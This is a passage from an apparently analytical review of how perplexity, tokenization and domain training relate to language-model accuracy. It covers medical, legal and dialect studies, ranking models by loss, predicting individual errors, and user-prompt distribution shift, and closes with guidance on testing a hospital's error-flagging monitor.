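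In *Learning Faster with Better Tokens*, Balde, Roy and colleagues (2026) used more training text and added a second profession. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B 10,000 medical or legal tokens, first overwriting vocabulary entries that the models rarely or never used. They then trained the models on 100 million tokens of domain text and had them summarise clinical case reports or Indian court judgments. The table gives Rouge-L scores for summaries of the source documents with the most split words.

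| Model and domain | Original model | Further training, old vocabulary | Further training, new vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, medicine | 24.39 | 26.29 | 26.68 |
| Qwen, medicine | 14.15 | 25.96 | 26.11 |
| Llama, law | 24.82 | 24.83 | 24.89 |
| Qwen, law | 9.97 | 25.16 | 23.60 |

The new vocabulary raised scores by less than half a point in medicine. In law, it barely raised Llama's score and lowered Qwen's by 1.56 points. Qwen's large improvement from further training probably has little to do with medical or legal knowledge, because its original scores in both domains were so low that it may have failed to write ordinary summaries.

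The clearest benefit was faster training. In medicine, the models with the new vocabulary reached their best results after 3,500 training steps, compared with 7,500 to 8,000 for the old vocabulary. In law, they needed 6,500 steps instead of 10,000 or more. The new vocabulary shortened ordinary medical texts by only about a tenth, so shorter texts cannot explain the whole difference. Whole words may be easier to learn than fragments, but small fluctuations in the scores can also affect which step looks best.

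Rouge-L may also miss some improvements. With the new vocabulary, Qwen's legal summaries scored lower on Rouge-L, but a language model acting as judge rated their faithfulness 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for the old vocabulary. However, the judge rated only about ten of Qwen's legal cases.

### Whether splitting causes harm or only marks rarity

Rare words are also the ones most often split into fragments, so the document counts could not separate the effect of splitting from the effect of rarity. A new vocabulary removes the fragments without adding any documents. Its small gains suggest that rarity matters more.

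That test has two weaknesses. The medical vocabularies added 50 to 98 million parameters, and the extra parameters may help for reasons unrelated to splitting. Also, a model that has learned a term as four pieces over trillions of tokens has to relearn it as one piece in a short time, which may hide some of the benefit.

In *The Word and the Way*, He, Frei and Schmitt (2026) avoided the second problem by training two German medical models from scratch on the same 13.5 gigabytes of text, one with a vocabulary built on general German and the other with one built on the medical text. Both models predict hidden words, as the models in *CardioLM* do, and need further training for each task. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of correct items that a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct.

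| Task | General vocabulary | Medical vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Marking diagnoses, treatments and drugs in discharge summaries | 82.09 | 84.74 |
| Marking medication details in cardiology letters | 89.13 | 90.40 |
| Marking medical concepts in cancer guidelines | 77.05 | 77.00 |
| Assigning disease codes to summaries of animal studies | 89.22 | 88.28 |
| Assigning medical specialties to case reports | 94.61 | 92.22 |

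The medical vocabulary helped most when the model had to mark exactly where a term begins and ends in a hospital letter, but it did not help with sorting whole documents. Differences of a point or two mean little because He and colleagues pre-trained each model only once and the case-report test has only about 53 documents. They also report the discharge-summary score as 83.33 in the text but 82.09 in the table.

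Models can also lose accuracy when splitting hardly changes. In Yang's experiments, the dialect gap persisted when models read the questions one character at a time. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (Srivastava and Chiang, 2026) reports a similar case in Arabic, which Llama 2 splits almost into single letters. Standard Arabic took 5.43 tokens per word and dialect text took 5.46, but accuracy at identifying the topic of matched sentences was 77.5% in standard Arabic and 73.9% in the dialects. Splitting probably makes terms slower to learn and their boundaries harder to mark, but these results suggest that rarity is the larger problem.

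### When training on a domain raises its perplexity

Continued pre-training addresses rarity directly by giving the model more text from the domain, but it does not always improve the prediction of new text from that domain. In *Adaptation Odyssey in LLMs*, Öncel, Bethge and colleagues (2024) trained each of five models, ranging from the smallest GPT-2 to a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, on one domain at a time. They compared perplexity on held-out text from the same domain before and after training, and reported the 20 domains with the most extreme changes. Perplexity fell on the scientific papers and rose on the Wikipedia domains.

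The Wikipedia text was more similar to the models' original training text, so the models had less to learn from it. This could explain a small improvement but not a decline. Overfitting doesn't explain the decline well either, because it improves a model's predictions of its training text, and on some Wikipedia domains loss rose even on text the model had just trained on.

A breakdown by token was more informative. Whatever the training domain, surprisal in OLMo 1B rose sharply on line-break tokens, which are among the most common in the text. Training on particle physics made "asymptotic" and "projections" easier to predict but made "specifically" and "complete" harder.

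A few common tokens can raise perplexity even when the model predicts most tokens better. Suppose line breaks make up 5 of every 100 tokens, and surprisal rises by 3 nats on each line break but falls by 0.1 nats on each of the other 95 tokens. The total rises by 15 − 9.5 = 5.5 nats per 100 tokens, so perplexity goes up by about 6%. In the clinical note with diluted medical terms, by contrast, a large improvement on five tokens barely changed the average.

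Öncel and colleagues did not test the models on any task, so the models with higher perplexity may still have learned something useful about the domain. Sharma and colleagues, who share an author with that study, addressed this gap with their term scores. Their training sequence ordered 12 subjects from least to most similar to artificial intelligence, and the term scores followed this order while perplexity did not.

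Perplexity did better in another of their comparisons, where it agreed with the term scores more closely than 16 multiple-choice tests did. During the original pre-training of OLMo 2, the multiple-choice scores levelled off about halfway through, while perplexity and the term scores kept improving. Perplexity may therefore be a reasonable guide to broad progress in pre-training but still miss what a model gains or loses when its training moves from one subject to another.

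### Similar perplexity, different accuracy

Two training mixtures can produce models with nearly the same perplexity but clearly different performance. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, took models trained mainly on English and adapted them to Basque, Arabic or Indonesian. They trained one version of each model only on the new language and the other on a mixture with 20% English tokens. They then measured perplexity on held-out text and accuracy on multiple-choice questions, both in the new language.

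| Model and language | Original: perplexity | Original: accuracy (%) | New language only: perplexity | New language only: accuracy (%) | With English: perplexity | With English: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Basque | 23.64 | 27.43 | 3.58 | 28.89 | 3.35 | 34.14 |
| Llama 2 13B, Basque | 13.66 | 29.52 | 2.79 | 35.20 | 2.82 | 42.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Basque | 2.18 | 42.31 | 1.82 | 54.84 | 1.73 | 55.75 |
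| Gemma 2 9B, Basque | 2.28 | 42.22 | 1.48 | 45.95 | 1.52 | 49.39 |
| Llama 2 7B, Arabic | 4.36 | 32.45 | 2.12 | 32.67 | 2.09 | 34.34 |
| Llama 2 7B, Indonesian | 6.27 | 26.65 | 3.05 | 26.92 | 3.25 | 30.79 |

Each mixture had the lower perplexity in three of the six rows, but the one with English had the higher accuracy in all six, by up to 7.3 points. Training on Basque alone cut Llama 2 7B's perplexity from 23.64 to 3.58 but raised its accuracy by only 1.5 points. In Indonesian, perplexity fell by half and accuracy rose by 0.3 points.

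Elhady and colleagues traced the difference to in-context learning, the ability to infer a task from examples in the prompt. Most of their test questions came after five worked examples. They created tasks called Copain, which use only numbers and letters, to measure this ability separately from language. In one task, the model has to infer from lines such as "85, 24, 63: 85" that the answer is the largest number. During training on Basque alone, Llama 2 7B's Copain score dropped from 44.67% to nearly zero in the first few steps and recovered only to 20.12%. With English in the mixture, it ended at 43.43%.

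The timing of the English text supports this explanation. When Elhady and colleagues included English only in the first 10% of training steps, Llama 2 7B reached 35.12% on the Basque questions, slightly more than with English throughout. In Indonesian, including English only at the start gave a little over half the benefit of including it throughout. Early exposure to English seems to protect an ability that the model would otherwise lose before it has learned much of the new language.

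The held-out text contained ordinary documents rather than lists of worked examples, so its perplexity could hardly reflect the lost skill. Elhady and colleagues also measured the model's perplexity on the answer labels in the Basque test questions. When the training text included no English, this perplexity jumped in the first steps, and the difference between right and wrong labels stayed small. Perplexity can therefore reveal a lost skill if the scored text requires that skill. However, calculating the difference between right and wrong labels requires an answer key, which a program monitoring users' questions doesn't have.

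The German medical models are another example of lower perplexity without better results. He and colleagues also made a third model by continuing to train a general German model. It used the same tokenizer as the from-scratch model with the general vocabulary and had lower perplexity throughout training. Yet it scored 76.03 on disease codes, compared with 89.22 for the from-scratch model, and did better on only one of the five tasks. Its cardiology scores are identical to those of the general model it started from, which may be a copying error, but such an error would not affect the gap on disease codes.

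### A medical model and medical jargon

Further training in a field does not always improve how well a model handles the field's terms. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared the general Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical text. In the first test, the models read a hospital note and had to choose the right definition of a term from five similar ones. The general model scored 76.1% and the medical one 74.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

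The second test asked whether a term in a note was jargon that a layperson probably wouldn't understand. The general model scored 58.8% and UltraMedical, the medical model, scored 53.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference between the models is too large to be chance. UltraMedical was also more overconfident on both tests, because its most confident answers were right less often than their probabilities implied.

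In 563 of the 565 cases where one model was right about a term and the other wrong, UltraMedical had called the term jargon and the general model had not. The medical model was therefore more inclined to answer "jargon", which lowered its score but is weak evidence of poor understanding. Keng and Sun raised its score to 56.1% by reducing the influence of the parts of the network that favoured that answer.

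The labels are also questionable. All the test terms came from a collection that experts had marked as difficult for patients. Keng and Sun then used a program to relabel a term as ordinary if its medical definition resembled a non-medical entry in Wiktionary. The program relabelled "tablet" and "addiction", which seems fair, but it may also have relabelled words that many patients would not understand.

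The study covers only one pair of models, which differ in training method as well as in exposure to medical text. Keng and Sun tried to train a better-controlled medical version, but it was too unreliable to use. They did not measure perplexity, so it is unclear whether UltraMedical predicts medical text better than the general model. The results are a reason not to assume that a specialist model understands specialist terms better, but they don't show that medical training generally does harm.

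### Preparing for dialects without dialect text

Training on altered standard text can make a model better at handling dialects. Srivastava and Chiang continued pre-training Llama 2 7B on German, Italian and Arabic web pages, mostly in the standard varieties. They trained one version on unaltered text and the others on text with random character changes, respellings based on how sounds differ between dialects, alternative ways of splitting words into tokens, or random replacement tokens.

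The researchers tested the models by training linear probes on standard-language examples and then applying them to dialect. Dialect scores were higher than the original model's in 43 of 45 comparisons, by an average of 3.0 points, and performance on the standard varieties hardly changed.

The next table covers German requests to a digital assistant, where the probe had to identify what the user wanted. Bits per character is calculated like bits per byte but divides by the number of characters. Similarity compares the model's internal vectors for matched standard and dialect requests, and a value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

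| Further training | Bits per character, dialect | Accuracy, dialect (%) | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 61.1 | 0.783 |
| Unaltered text | 3.3 | 65.4 | 0.852 |
| Alternative splits | 3.7 | 63.3 | 0.824 |
| Random replacement tokens | 3.6 | 64.1 | 0.871 |
| Sound-based respellings | 3.3 | 67.4 | 0.878 |
| Random character changes | 3.2 | 71.2 | 0.902 |

Training with alternative splits made the model slightly worse at predicting dialect text, but its accuracy rose by 2.2 points. Training on unaltered text and training on text with random character changes led to almost the same bits per character, but accuracies that differed by 5.8 points. The original model scored 94.2% on standard German, so even the best training closed less than a third of the gap between dialect and standard German.

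Across languages and tasks, the improvement from training on text with random character changes was almost uncorrelated with the improvement in bits per character (0.01) but strongly correlated with the increase in similarity (0.81). For training on unaltered text, the correlation with the improvement in bits per character was 0.38. Models may therefore become more robust in different ways, only some of which involve predicting dialect text better.

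The correlation of 0.81 appears to cover only the 11 dialects with matched texts. Seven of these are Arabic dialects whose similarity started at about 0.99 and could hardly rise, so much of the correlation could reflect a contrast between German, which had room to improve, and Arabic. The tests also relied on probes, so they don't show whether the model would write better replies to dialect speakers. In a smaller trial with Qwen2 7B, random character changes raised accuracy on the German dialect requests from 61.9% to 70.3% but slightly lowered scores for recognising names in German and Arabic dialects.

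### What the interventions show about cause

The Basque experiment is some of the best evidence that a shortage of training text causes errors. Less than 0.005% of Llama 2's original training text was Basque. After further training on Basque and English, the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 29.52% to 42.52%. The questions were the same both times, so the new training must have caused the improvement. The added English cannot easily explain it, since English was already the model's main language.

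Lower perplexity may not have caused the improvement. Training on Indonesian alone lowered perplexity greatly with almost no gain in accuracy, while training with alternative splits improved accuracy on German dialects without lowering surprisal. A fall in perplexity is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for better performance. Training changes many things in a model at once, including its knowledge, its response to unusual spelling and its ability to follow examples. Each of these changes affects perplexity only as far as it affects how well the model predicts the text being scored.

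A warning system compares inputs given to a single model, so high perplexity could still help it pick out risky questions even if lowering perplexity does not improve the answers. A direct test would add training documents on selected terms or dialects, then check whether errors fell most on the questions whose perplexity fell most. None of these studies made that comparison. For a hospital that trains a model on its own notes, lower perplexity on new notes cannot replace a test of the model's summaries or answers.

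## Forecasting errors, and observing real users

A hospital could compare the perplexity of different datasets under one model to decide which kinds of document need extra checking. It could compare several models on one dataset to choose between them. It could also compare single inputs under one model, as a warning system must, to pick out requests whose answers a clinician should review. Good results in one of these comparisons do not guarantee good results in another.

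Suppose a model gets 5% of billing questions and 30% of cardiology questions wrong, and its average perplexity is 8 on the billing questions and 20 on the cardiology ones. Perplexity ranks the two datasets correctly by error rate. But if the cardiology questions the model gets wrong have the same distribution of perplexities as those it gets right, perplexity is no more useful than the label "cardiology" for choosing which cardiology answers to check.

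### Ranking datasets

Sengupta, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Language Model Generalization in Low-Resource Extractive QA*, compared datasets from five fields for extractive question answering, in which a model has to copy the answer from a passage. They joined each dataset's passages and questions into one text, measured each model's perplexity on it, and compared that perplexity with the model's F1, which here reflects how many words its answers share with the correct ones.

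The correlation between perplexity and F1 was −0.90 for Platypus and −0.77 for Falcon, two models that generate text. It was −0.48 for RoBERTa and −0.17 for BERT, two older models that predict hidden words from the text on both sides. All four correlations have the expected sign, but only the one for Platypus is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which with only five datasets requires a correlation stronger than about −0.88.

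An obvious cause of BERT's errors is answer length, which the perplexity of passages and questions does not measure. The researchers had trained BERT to answer questions only on SQuAD, a Wikipedia-based dataset with short answers, and it kept giving short answers on the other datasets. The table shows average answer lengths in characters and each dataset's similarity to SQuAD, which Sengupta and colleagues calculated from the average of BERT's internal vectors for each dataset.

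| Dataset | Correct answer | BERT's answer | Similarity to SQuAD | BERT's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 19 | 18 | | 88 |
| DuoRC (film plots) | 14 | 15 | 0.92 | 69 |
| COVID-QA (medical papers) | 93 | 29 | 0.90 | 42 |
| CUAD (contracts) | 120 | 34 | 0.86 | 15 |
| TechQA (technical support) | 157 | 18 | 0.82 | 9 |

Even a perfect 25-character extract from a 100-character answer would have an F1 of only about 40. Much of BERT's drop on the specialised datasets could therefore come from a mismatch in the expected form of the answer rather than from unfamiliar medical or legal language.

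Ranking the four unfamiliar datasets by similarity score gives the same order as ranking them by BERT's or RoBERTa's F1. Perplexity did much worse for both models. But a random ordering of four datasets has a 1 in 24 chance of being right, and ranking by the length of the correct answers gives the same order, so this is only weak evidence that embedding-based measures rank datasets better than perplexity does.

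Ordinary words with a specialised meaning, such as "consideration" in contract law, may also cause errors that perplexity could miss. Sengupta and colleagues compared the internal vectors for "party" in contracts with those for "party" meaning a celebration. In Falcon, the average similarity between the two senses was 0.97, almost the same as the 0.98 within each sense. In Platypus, it was 0.40 between senses and about 0.6 within them. Falcon's vectors may be similar for all words, so the result does not prove that Falcon confuses the two senses.

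*DataMan* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines which tests perplexity predicts badly. DataMan is a program that rates the quality of pre-training documents. To design the ratings, the researchers took the documents with the highest and lowest 2% of perplexity from each source and asked GPT-4 to explain what made them so hard or easy to predict. They used the explanations to develop 13 criteria, including accuracy, coherence, originality and consistent style, plus an overall score. Because so many properties can push perplexity to an extreme, a high value doesn't necessarily mean that the subject matter is unfamiliar.

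Peng and colleagues then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on documents that DataMan had selected. As the overall score of the training documents rose from 1 to 5, the models improved in perplexity and on ten tests that gave worked examples in the prompt. In finer comparisons, perplexity and test results sometimes diverged, most of all on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects. The researchers attribute this to domain mismatch and the complexity of the tasks. For a hospital, perplexity is therefore likely to be a poorer guide to a task that requires several steps of reasoning than to one that mostly requires fluent reading.

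### Ranking models

Perplexity works much better for ranking models that differ widely in ability. Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, measured the bits per byte of 90 open models on pages from 9,841 websites. They then calculated, for each website j, how well a model's loss there predicted its benchmark results. In normalised form, their coefficient is

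γⱼ = average over pairs of models k and l of sign(yₖ − yₗ) × (rₖⱼ − rₗⱼ)

where y is a model's error rate on the benchmark and rₖⱼ is the rank of model k's loss on website j, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The coefficient is positive if models with lower loss on the website also make fewer errors. Perfect agreement gives about 0.33, because two ranks picked at random differ by a third on average.

In a later experiment with a different collection of web pages and an average of 22 benchmarks, the coefficients ranged from −0.07 to 0.32. Loss on the best websites ranked the models almost perfectly, while loss on the worst was useless or slightly misleading.

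To test predictions on new models, Thrush and colleagues repeatedly fitted their method to 80% of the models and predicted the ranking of the other 20%. Across eight tests, the predictions explained between 78% and 93% of the variation in rank. Averaging each model's loss over all the websites did nearly as well, explaining between 75% and 92%. Their method did better on seven of the eight tests, but never by more than 3.6 percentage points.

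The plain average works well, which suggests that most of the predictive power comes from the models' general ability. A larger or better-trained model predicts almost all text better and also answers more questions correctly. General ability does not help compare two requests to the same model, because it is the same for both.

The differences between websites also mostly reflected things other than gaps in one model's training. The strongest pattern the researchers found in the table of losses separated the websites by language. The next corresponded to the websites' average bits per byte, so some websites were harder to predict in general. Differences in intrinsic entropy would produce such a pattern.

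Models with unusual training data were harder to rank. Many of the worst predictions were for models trained on code, on several languages, or on text written by GPT-4. A hospital comparing a general model with a medical one faces a similar problem, so it should not rely on their loss on ordinary web pages.

Thrush and colleagues also used the coefficients to select training text, which tests whether the coefficients are useful. They trained models with 160 million parameters on text resembling the websites with the highest coefficients. Among seven ways of selecting data, theirs had an average rank of 1.75 across eight tests, behind the best hand-designed filter (1.375) and ahead of random selection (3.75). In larger experiments announced in advance, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the method helped on raw web text but not on text that had already been heavily filtered. Nearly all the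 coefficients for the filtered text were above 0.29, which left little basis for selection.

The relationship between perplexity and task performance can reverse when models differ mainly in the mixture of their training text. *Aioli* (2024) compared methods for choosing how much text to take from each of seven sources. Models with lower perplexity tended to have lower average task scores (correlation 0.53). The method with the best task scores left out three of the sources. Leaving them out would raise average perplexity if the test text included those sources, but it would not matter for tasks that did not need them.

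This fits the weak correlations that Schaeffer and Koyejo found among models that differed mainly in their tokenizers. Perplexity can distinguish a strong model from a weak one, but it is unreliable for choosing between similar models.

### Flagging single inputs

In *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025) tried to predict a model's individual errors before it generated any output. Seven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters classified expressions in sentences as literal or figurative. The sentences came from five datasets: one on idioms, two on metaphors, and two on metonymy, in which a word stands for something associated with it, as "Washington" can stand for the US government.

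Their main idea was to replace the average probability with a description of how predictability varies over the sentence. Besides the surprisal of each token, they used three other measures:

- **Entropy**, the model's uncertainty about the next token before it sees that token.
- **Contextual influence**, the amount by which a token changes the log-probability of the token after it. To calculate this, the model has to score the next token again with the current one removed.
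- **Confidence-weighted surprisal**, which adds a penalty to the surprisal if the model spread its probability over many tokens.

They took the mean and the maximum of each measure over the sentence. They then trained a small classifier on examples of right and wrong answers to predict whether the model would make an error. A second version also used measures for the expression itself and the words next to it, which the datasets mark.

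They compared these classifiers with others that each received only one simple measure. The first measure was the average log-probability, which carries the same information as perplexity. The second was the average probability of the model's most likely token at each position, and the third was Oddballness, an existing measure of how anomalous a token is.

The table gives F1 for detecting errors when the classifier was a small neural network. The metaphor results are for TroFi, the harder of the two metaphor datasets.

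| Model and test | Average log-probability | Measures over the sentence | With the expression marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, idioms | 0.0 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, metaphors | 0.0 | 20.9 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, idioms | 0.0 | 5.7 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, metaphors | 0.0 | 26.1 | 35.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, idioms | 85.3 | 84.8 | 81.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, metaphors | 89.2 | 89.2 | 84.6 |

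For the larger models, the average failed completely in these tests, while the more detailed measures detected some errors. Marking the expression's location helped further, as expected if averaging hides the tokens that matter. With logistic regression, a simpler classifier, the contrast on Llama 3.1 8B's idioms was less extreme, with scores of 22.8 for the average, 27.7 for the sentence measures and 41.0 with the expression marked.

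The high scores for the smallest Llama model are not evidence that its errors are easy to detect, because a classifier can score high by flagging every input if the model is usually wrong. If a model is wrong on a share e of the inputs, flagging all of them gives an F1 of 2e/(1 + e). On the metaphors, all three simple measures scored exactly 89.2 with both kinds of classifier, which matches flagging every sentence if the model got 81% of them wrong. The paper describes the gains from the detailed measures as especially visible on smaller models, but those measures added nothing for this one.

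An F1 of 0 means only that the classifier caught no errors at the chosen threshold. A classifier with weak evidence and few errors to learn from may never flag anything, but a lower threshold could have caught some errors, with more false alarms. The score of 35.2 for Qwen2.5 14B is also hard to judge, because flagging every sentence would score about the same if the model got 21% of them wrong. AUROC would have been a better basis for comparison because it does not depend on a threshold.

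When Mi and colleagues removed one measure at a time from the neural classifier, removing entropy or contextual influence usually hurt performance most. For Qwen2.5 7B on idioms, removing entropy lowered F1 by 25 points, from 27 to almost zero, while removing surprisal lowered it by 14. This makes sense for idioms, because their words are often common and the later ones are easy to predict once the phrase has begun, so a model can misread an idiom even when every word has low surprisal.

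Using the method in practice would be harder than the paper suggests. Mi and colleagues say it suits models behind an API because it needs only token log-probabilities. However, many APIs do not return these for the input, and calculating entropy exactly requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary. The classifier also needs labelled errors for training, and the method uses expressions marked by human annotators, which a user's request does not have. The results are for one dataset at a time, so they do not show whether a classifier trained on idioms would detect that a model had misread a contract.

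### Shifts among real users

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied requests that people had actually sent to a chatbot. Their method, called LENS, uses WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from users who got free access to OpenAI models in exchange for their data. Seegmiller and Preum took the opening request and the first reply from 479,000 English conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. They divided these in three ways:

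- by time, into 12 periods of equal size that they call months;
- by user group, according to how early people joined and how many requests they sent per day, which gave eight usable groups;
- by place, using nine cities, states and regions, including California, Paris and Tokyo.

The researchers created 192 settings by pairing training requests from one part of the data with test requests from another. In each setting, they compared two instruction-tuned versions of the same base model. The matched version was trained on requests from the same part as the test requests, such as California, and the shifted version on requests from a different part, such as Tokyo. For each of 100 test requests, GPT-4o chose the better of the two answers or declared a tie. The researchers trained 81 shifted models in all, using three base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

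The shift in this study is therefore between the requests used for instruction tuning and those used for testing. The results help answer whether a model tuned on one set of users' requests serves another set of users as well as it could. They do not show what happens when requests are unlike the pre-training text, because both versions had the same pre-training.

### What the four measures registered

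Seegmiller and Preum used four measures to compare the training requests with the test requests. MAUVE, originally developed to compare machine-written text with human text, groups the requests' internal vectors into clusters and compares the share of each collection that falls into each cluster. Its value is near 1 when the two collections are alike and near 0 when they barely overlap. The Δ-score is the probability that a random test request is more typical of the training collection than a random training request is, so 0.5 means no shift. BLEU is higher when the collections share more word sequences. The fourth measure was the tuned model's perplexity on the test requests.

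As a baseline, they also applied the measures to 72 pairs of collections drawn at random from all the English requests. The last three columns give the shifted version's results against the matched version.

| Division | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU | Perplexity, as reported | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.0100 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.0075 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
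| Place | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.0186 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random pairs | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.0086 | | | |

MAUVE clearly separated all three kinds of shift from the random pairs, but perplexity did not. Its average was slightly lower for user groups than for random pairs, although the shifted models lost 87% of their comparisons for user groups. Its average for places was about twice that for random pairs, but it varied so much between settings that even this difference is only about half a standard deviation.

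The reported values can't be ordinary perplexities, which are never below 1, so Seegmiller and Preum must have rescaled them. They don't explain how. If a few extreme settings determined the scale, the rescaling could have squeezed real differences into a narrow range. The result is still a reason not to rely on perplexity to detect a change in users, but the evidence would be stronger with the original values.

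Seegmiller and Preum suggest that perplexity changed little because the models were pre-trained on so much text. A model trained on much of the web can predict a request from Tokyo about as well as one from California, whichever it was tuned on. If instruction tuning trained the models to predict only the replies, as is usual, it would add to this effect, because a few thousand examples might then hardly change how the models predict requests.

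Differences in entropy could also hide a shift between user groups. The researchers read 90 pairs of requests their measures had picked out as typical of the shifts. Heavy users often sent the same template repeatedly with small changes, while light users asked about a wider range of things. Repetitive templates are easy to predict even if none were in the training data, so heavy users' requests could lower average perplexity and cancel out a rise elsewhere.

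### What it means to lose 73% of comparisons

The paper's abstract describes the overall result as a large drop in performance, with an average loss of 73%. This is the share of comparisons that the shifted version lost, averaged over all settings. It does not mean that the answers were 73% worse, or that 73% of them were wrong. A slightly clearer answer counts as a full win, so a model could lose most comparisons even if all its answers were acceptable.

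A model also loses some comparisons even against an equally good one. For shifts over time, the shifted version lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%. Two equally good models with the same number of ties would each have lost about 41%, so the effect of time was small, but it tended to grow with the interval between training and testing. One version of Qwen2.5 7B, tuned on requests up to month 3 and tested on month 7, lost 53% and won 30%.

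The MAUVE scores of the three divisions did not follow the order of damage. The divisions by time and by user group had similar scores, 0.54 and 0.61, but the loss rate was about twice as high for user groups. The shift between user groups was the mildest of the three on all four measures.

The matched models' lower win rate in the time comparisons may be partly due to how Seegmiller and Preum built them. For user groups and places, the matched model learned only from the group that supplied the test requests. For time, it learned from all months up to and including the test month. If the test month was month 5, only about a sixth of the model's training requests came from that month. This gave the matched model a much smaller advantage, so its lower win rate does not show that changes over time are less harmful.

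MAUVE did better within one division, where the matched models are comparable. Requests from Tokyo and California were unusually similar (MAUVE 0.54). The model tuned on Tokyo requests lost 77% of comparisons on Californian requests, compared with an average of 88% for places. Averaged by interval, MAUVE also fell over time as loss rates rose.

The losses between user groups and places are surprisingly one-sided. The two versions share a base model and differ only in 5,000 to 10,000 tuning examples, yet the shifted version won just 1% or 2% of comparisons. Better tuning examples in some groups cannot explain this, because each group's model was the shifted version in some settings and the matched version in others, and a model with better examples would have won in both roles.

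A few prolific users could account for some of the pattern. Two of the sample requests from Pennsylvania are for scripts about American college sport, which suggests that one person may have supplied many of the requests from that state. The researchers removed exact duplicates and kept the test requests out of the matched version's training data, but that data could still contain near-copies of test requests from the same person. The filter for English text also let through at least one request in French, from Paris.

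A control would show how much of the loss rate comes from the shift. The researchers could tune two versions of the model on separate random samples from the same group and have GPT-4o compare them. If the shift causes the losses, the two versions should win about equally often. The paper uses random pairs as a baseline for the four shift measures, but not for the loss rates. Without this control, the study is good evidence that requests differ greatly between groups, but weaker evidence about how much those differences harm the answers.

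### Testing a monitor before relying on it

Comparing collections of requests can't replace checking individual ones. A hospital could use MAUVE to detect that this month's requests differ from last month's, but MAUVE doesn't score single requests. To score one, the hospital could measure the distance between its internal vector and those of familiar requests. The Δ-score uses a similar calculation to rate how typical each text is of a collection.

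Whichever measure it uses, the hospital needs clinicians to judge the model's answers to a sample of real requests, including some that the monitor did not flag. Reviewing only the flagged requests reveals the false alarms but none of the missed failures, such as invented answers to fluent questions about facts the model never learned.

The next table compares three monitors on 10,000 requests, 500 of which received a wrong answer. Each monitor flags 1,000 requests. The values are invented.

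| Monitor | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50 | 450 | 950 |
| Perplexity | 110 | 390 | 890 |
| Distance from familiar requests | 150 | 350 | 850 |

Here perplexity catches more than twice as many failures as random choice, but it misses 78% of them, and clinicians would find nothing wrong with 89% of the answers they reviewed. The distance measure does better for the same amount of review work. Flagging 500 requests with each monitor might do better still if the two catch different failures, so the hospital should also check how much the failures they catch overlap.

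Failures are rare, so a reliable estimate of the monitor's catch rate requires a large sample. If clinicians review 1,000 random requests and find 50 failures, 15 of which the monitor had flagged, the estimated catch rate is 30%. With so few failures, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 44%. Reviewing more requests just below the threshold would help show whether lowering it slightly would catch many more failures.

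The hospital should choose the threshold on one set of requests and test it on later requests from other people. Otherwise, repeated templates from a few heavy users could make the monitor look better than it is. The hospital should also repeat the test whenever it changes the model, because a new tokenizer or new training can change the perplexity of every request.

The results also need to be broken down by department and dialect. A monitor that only recognises cardiology questions would seem to predict errors across the hospital, as in the example with billing questions, but would not help the cardiologists. A single perplexity threshold would flag dialect speakers' questions more often, even when the model answered them correctly. If a monitor had flagged every AAVE question in Yang's tests, 88% of its flags would have been false alarms for GPT-5.5 with step-by-step reasoning.
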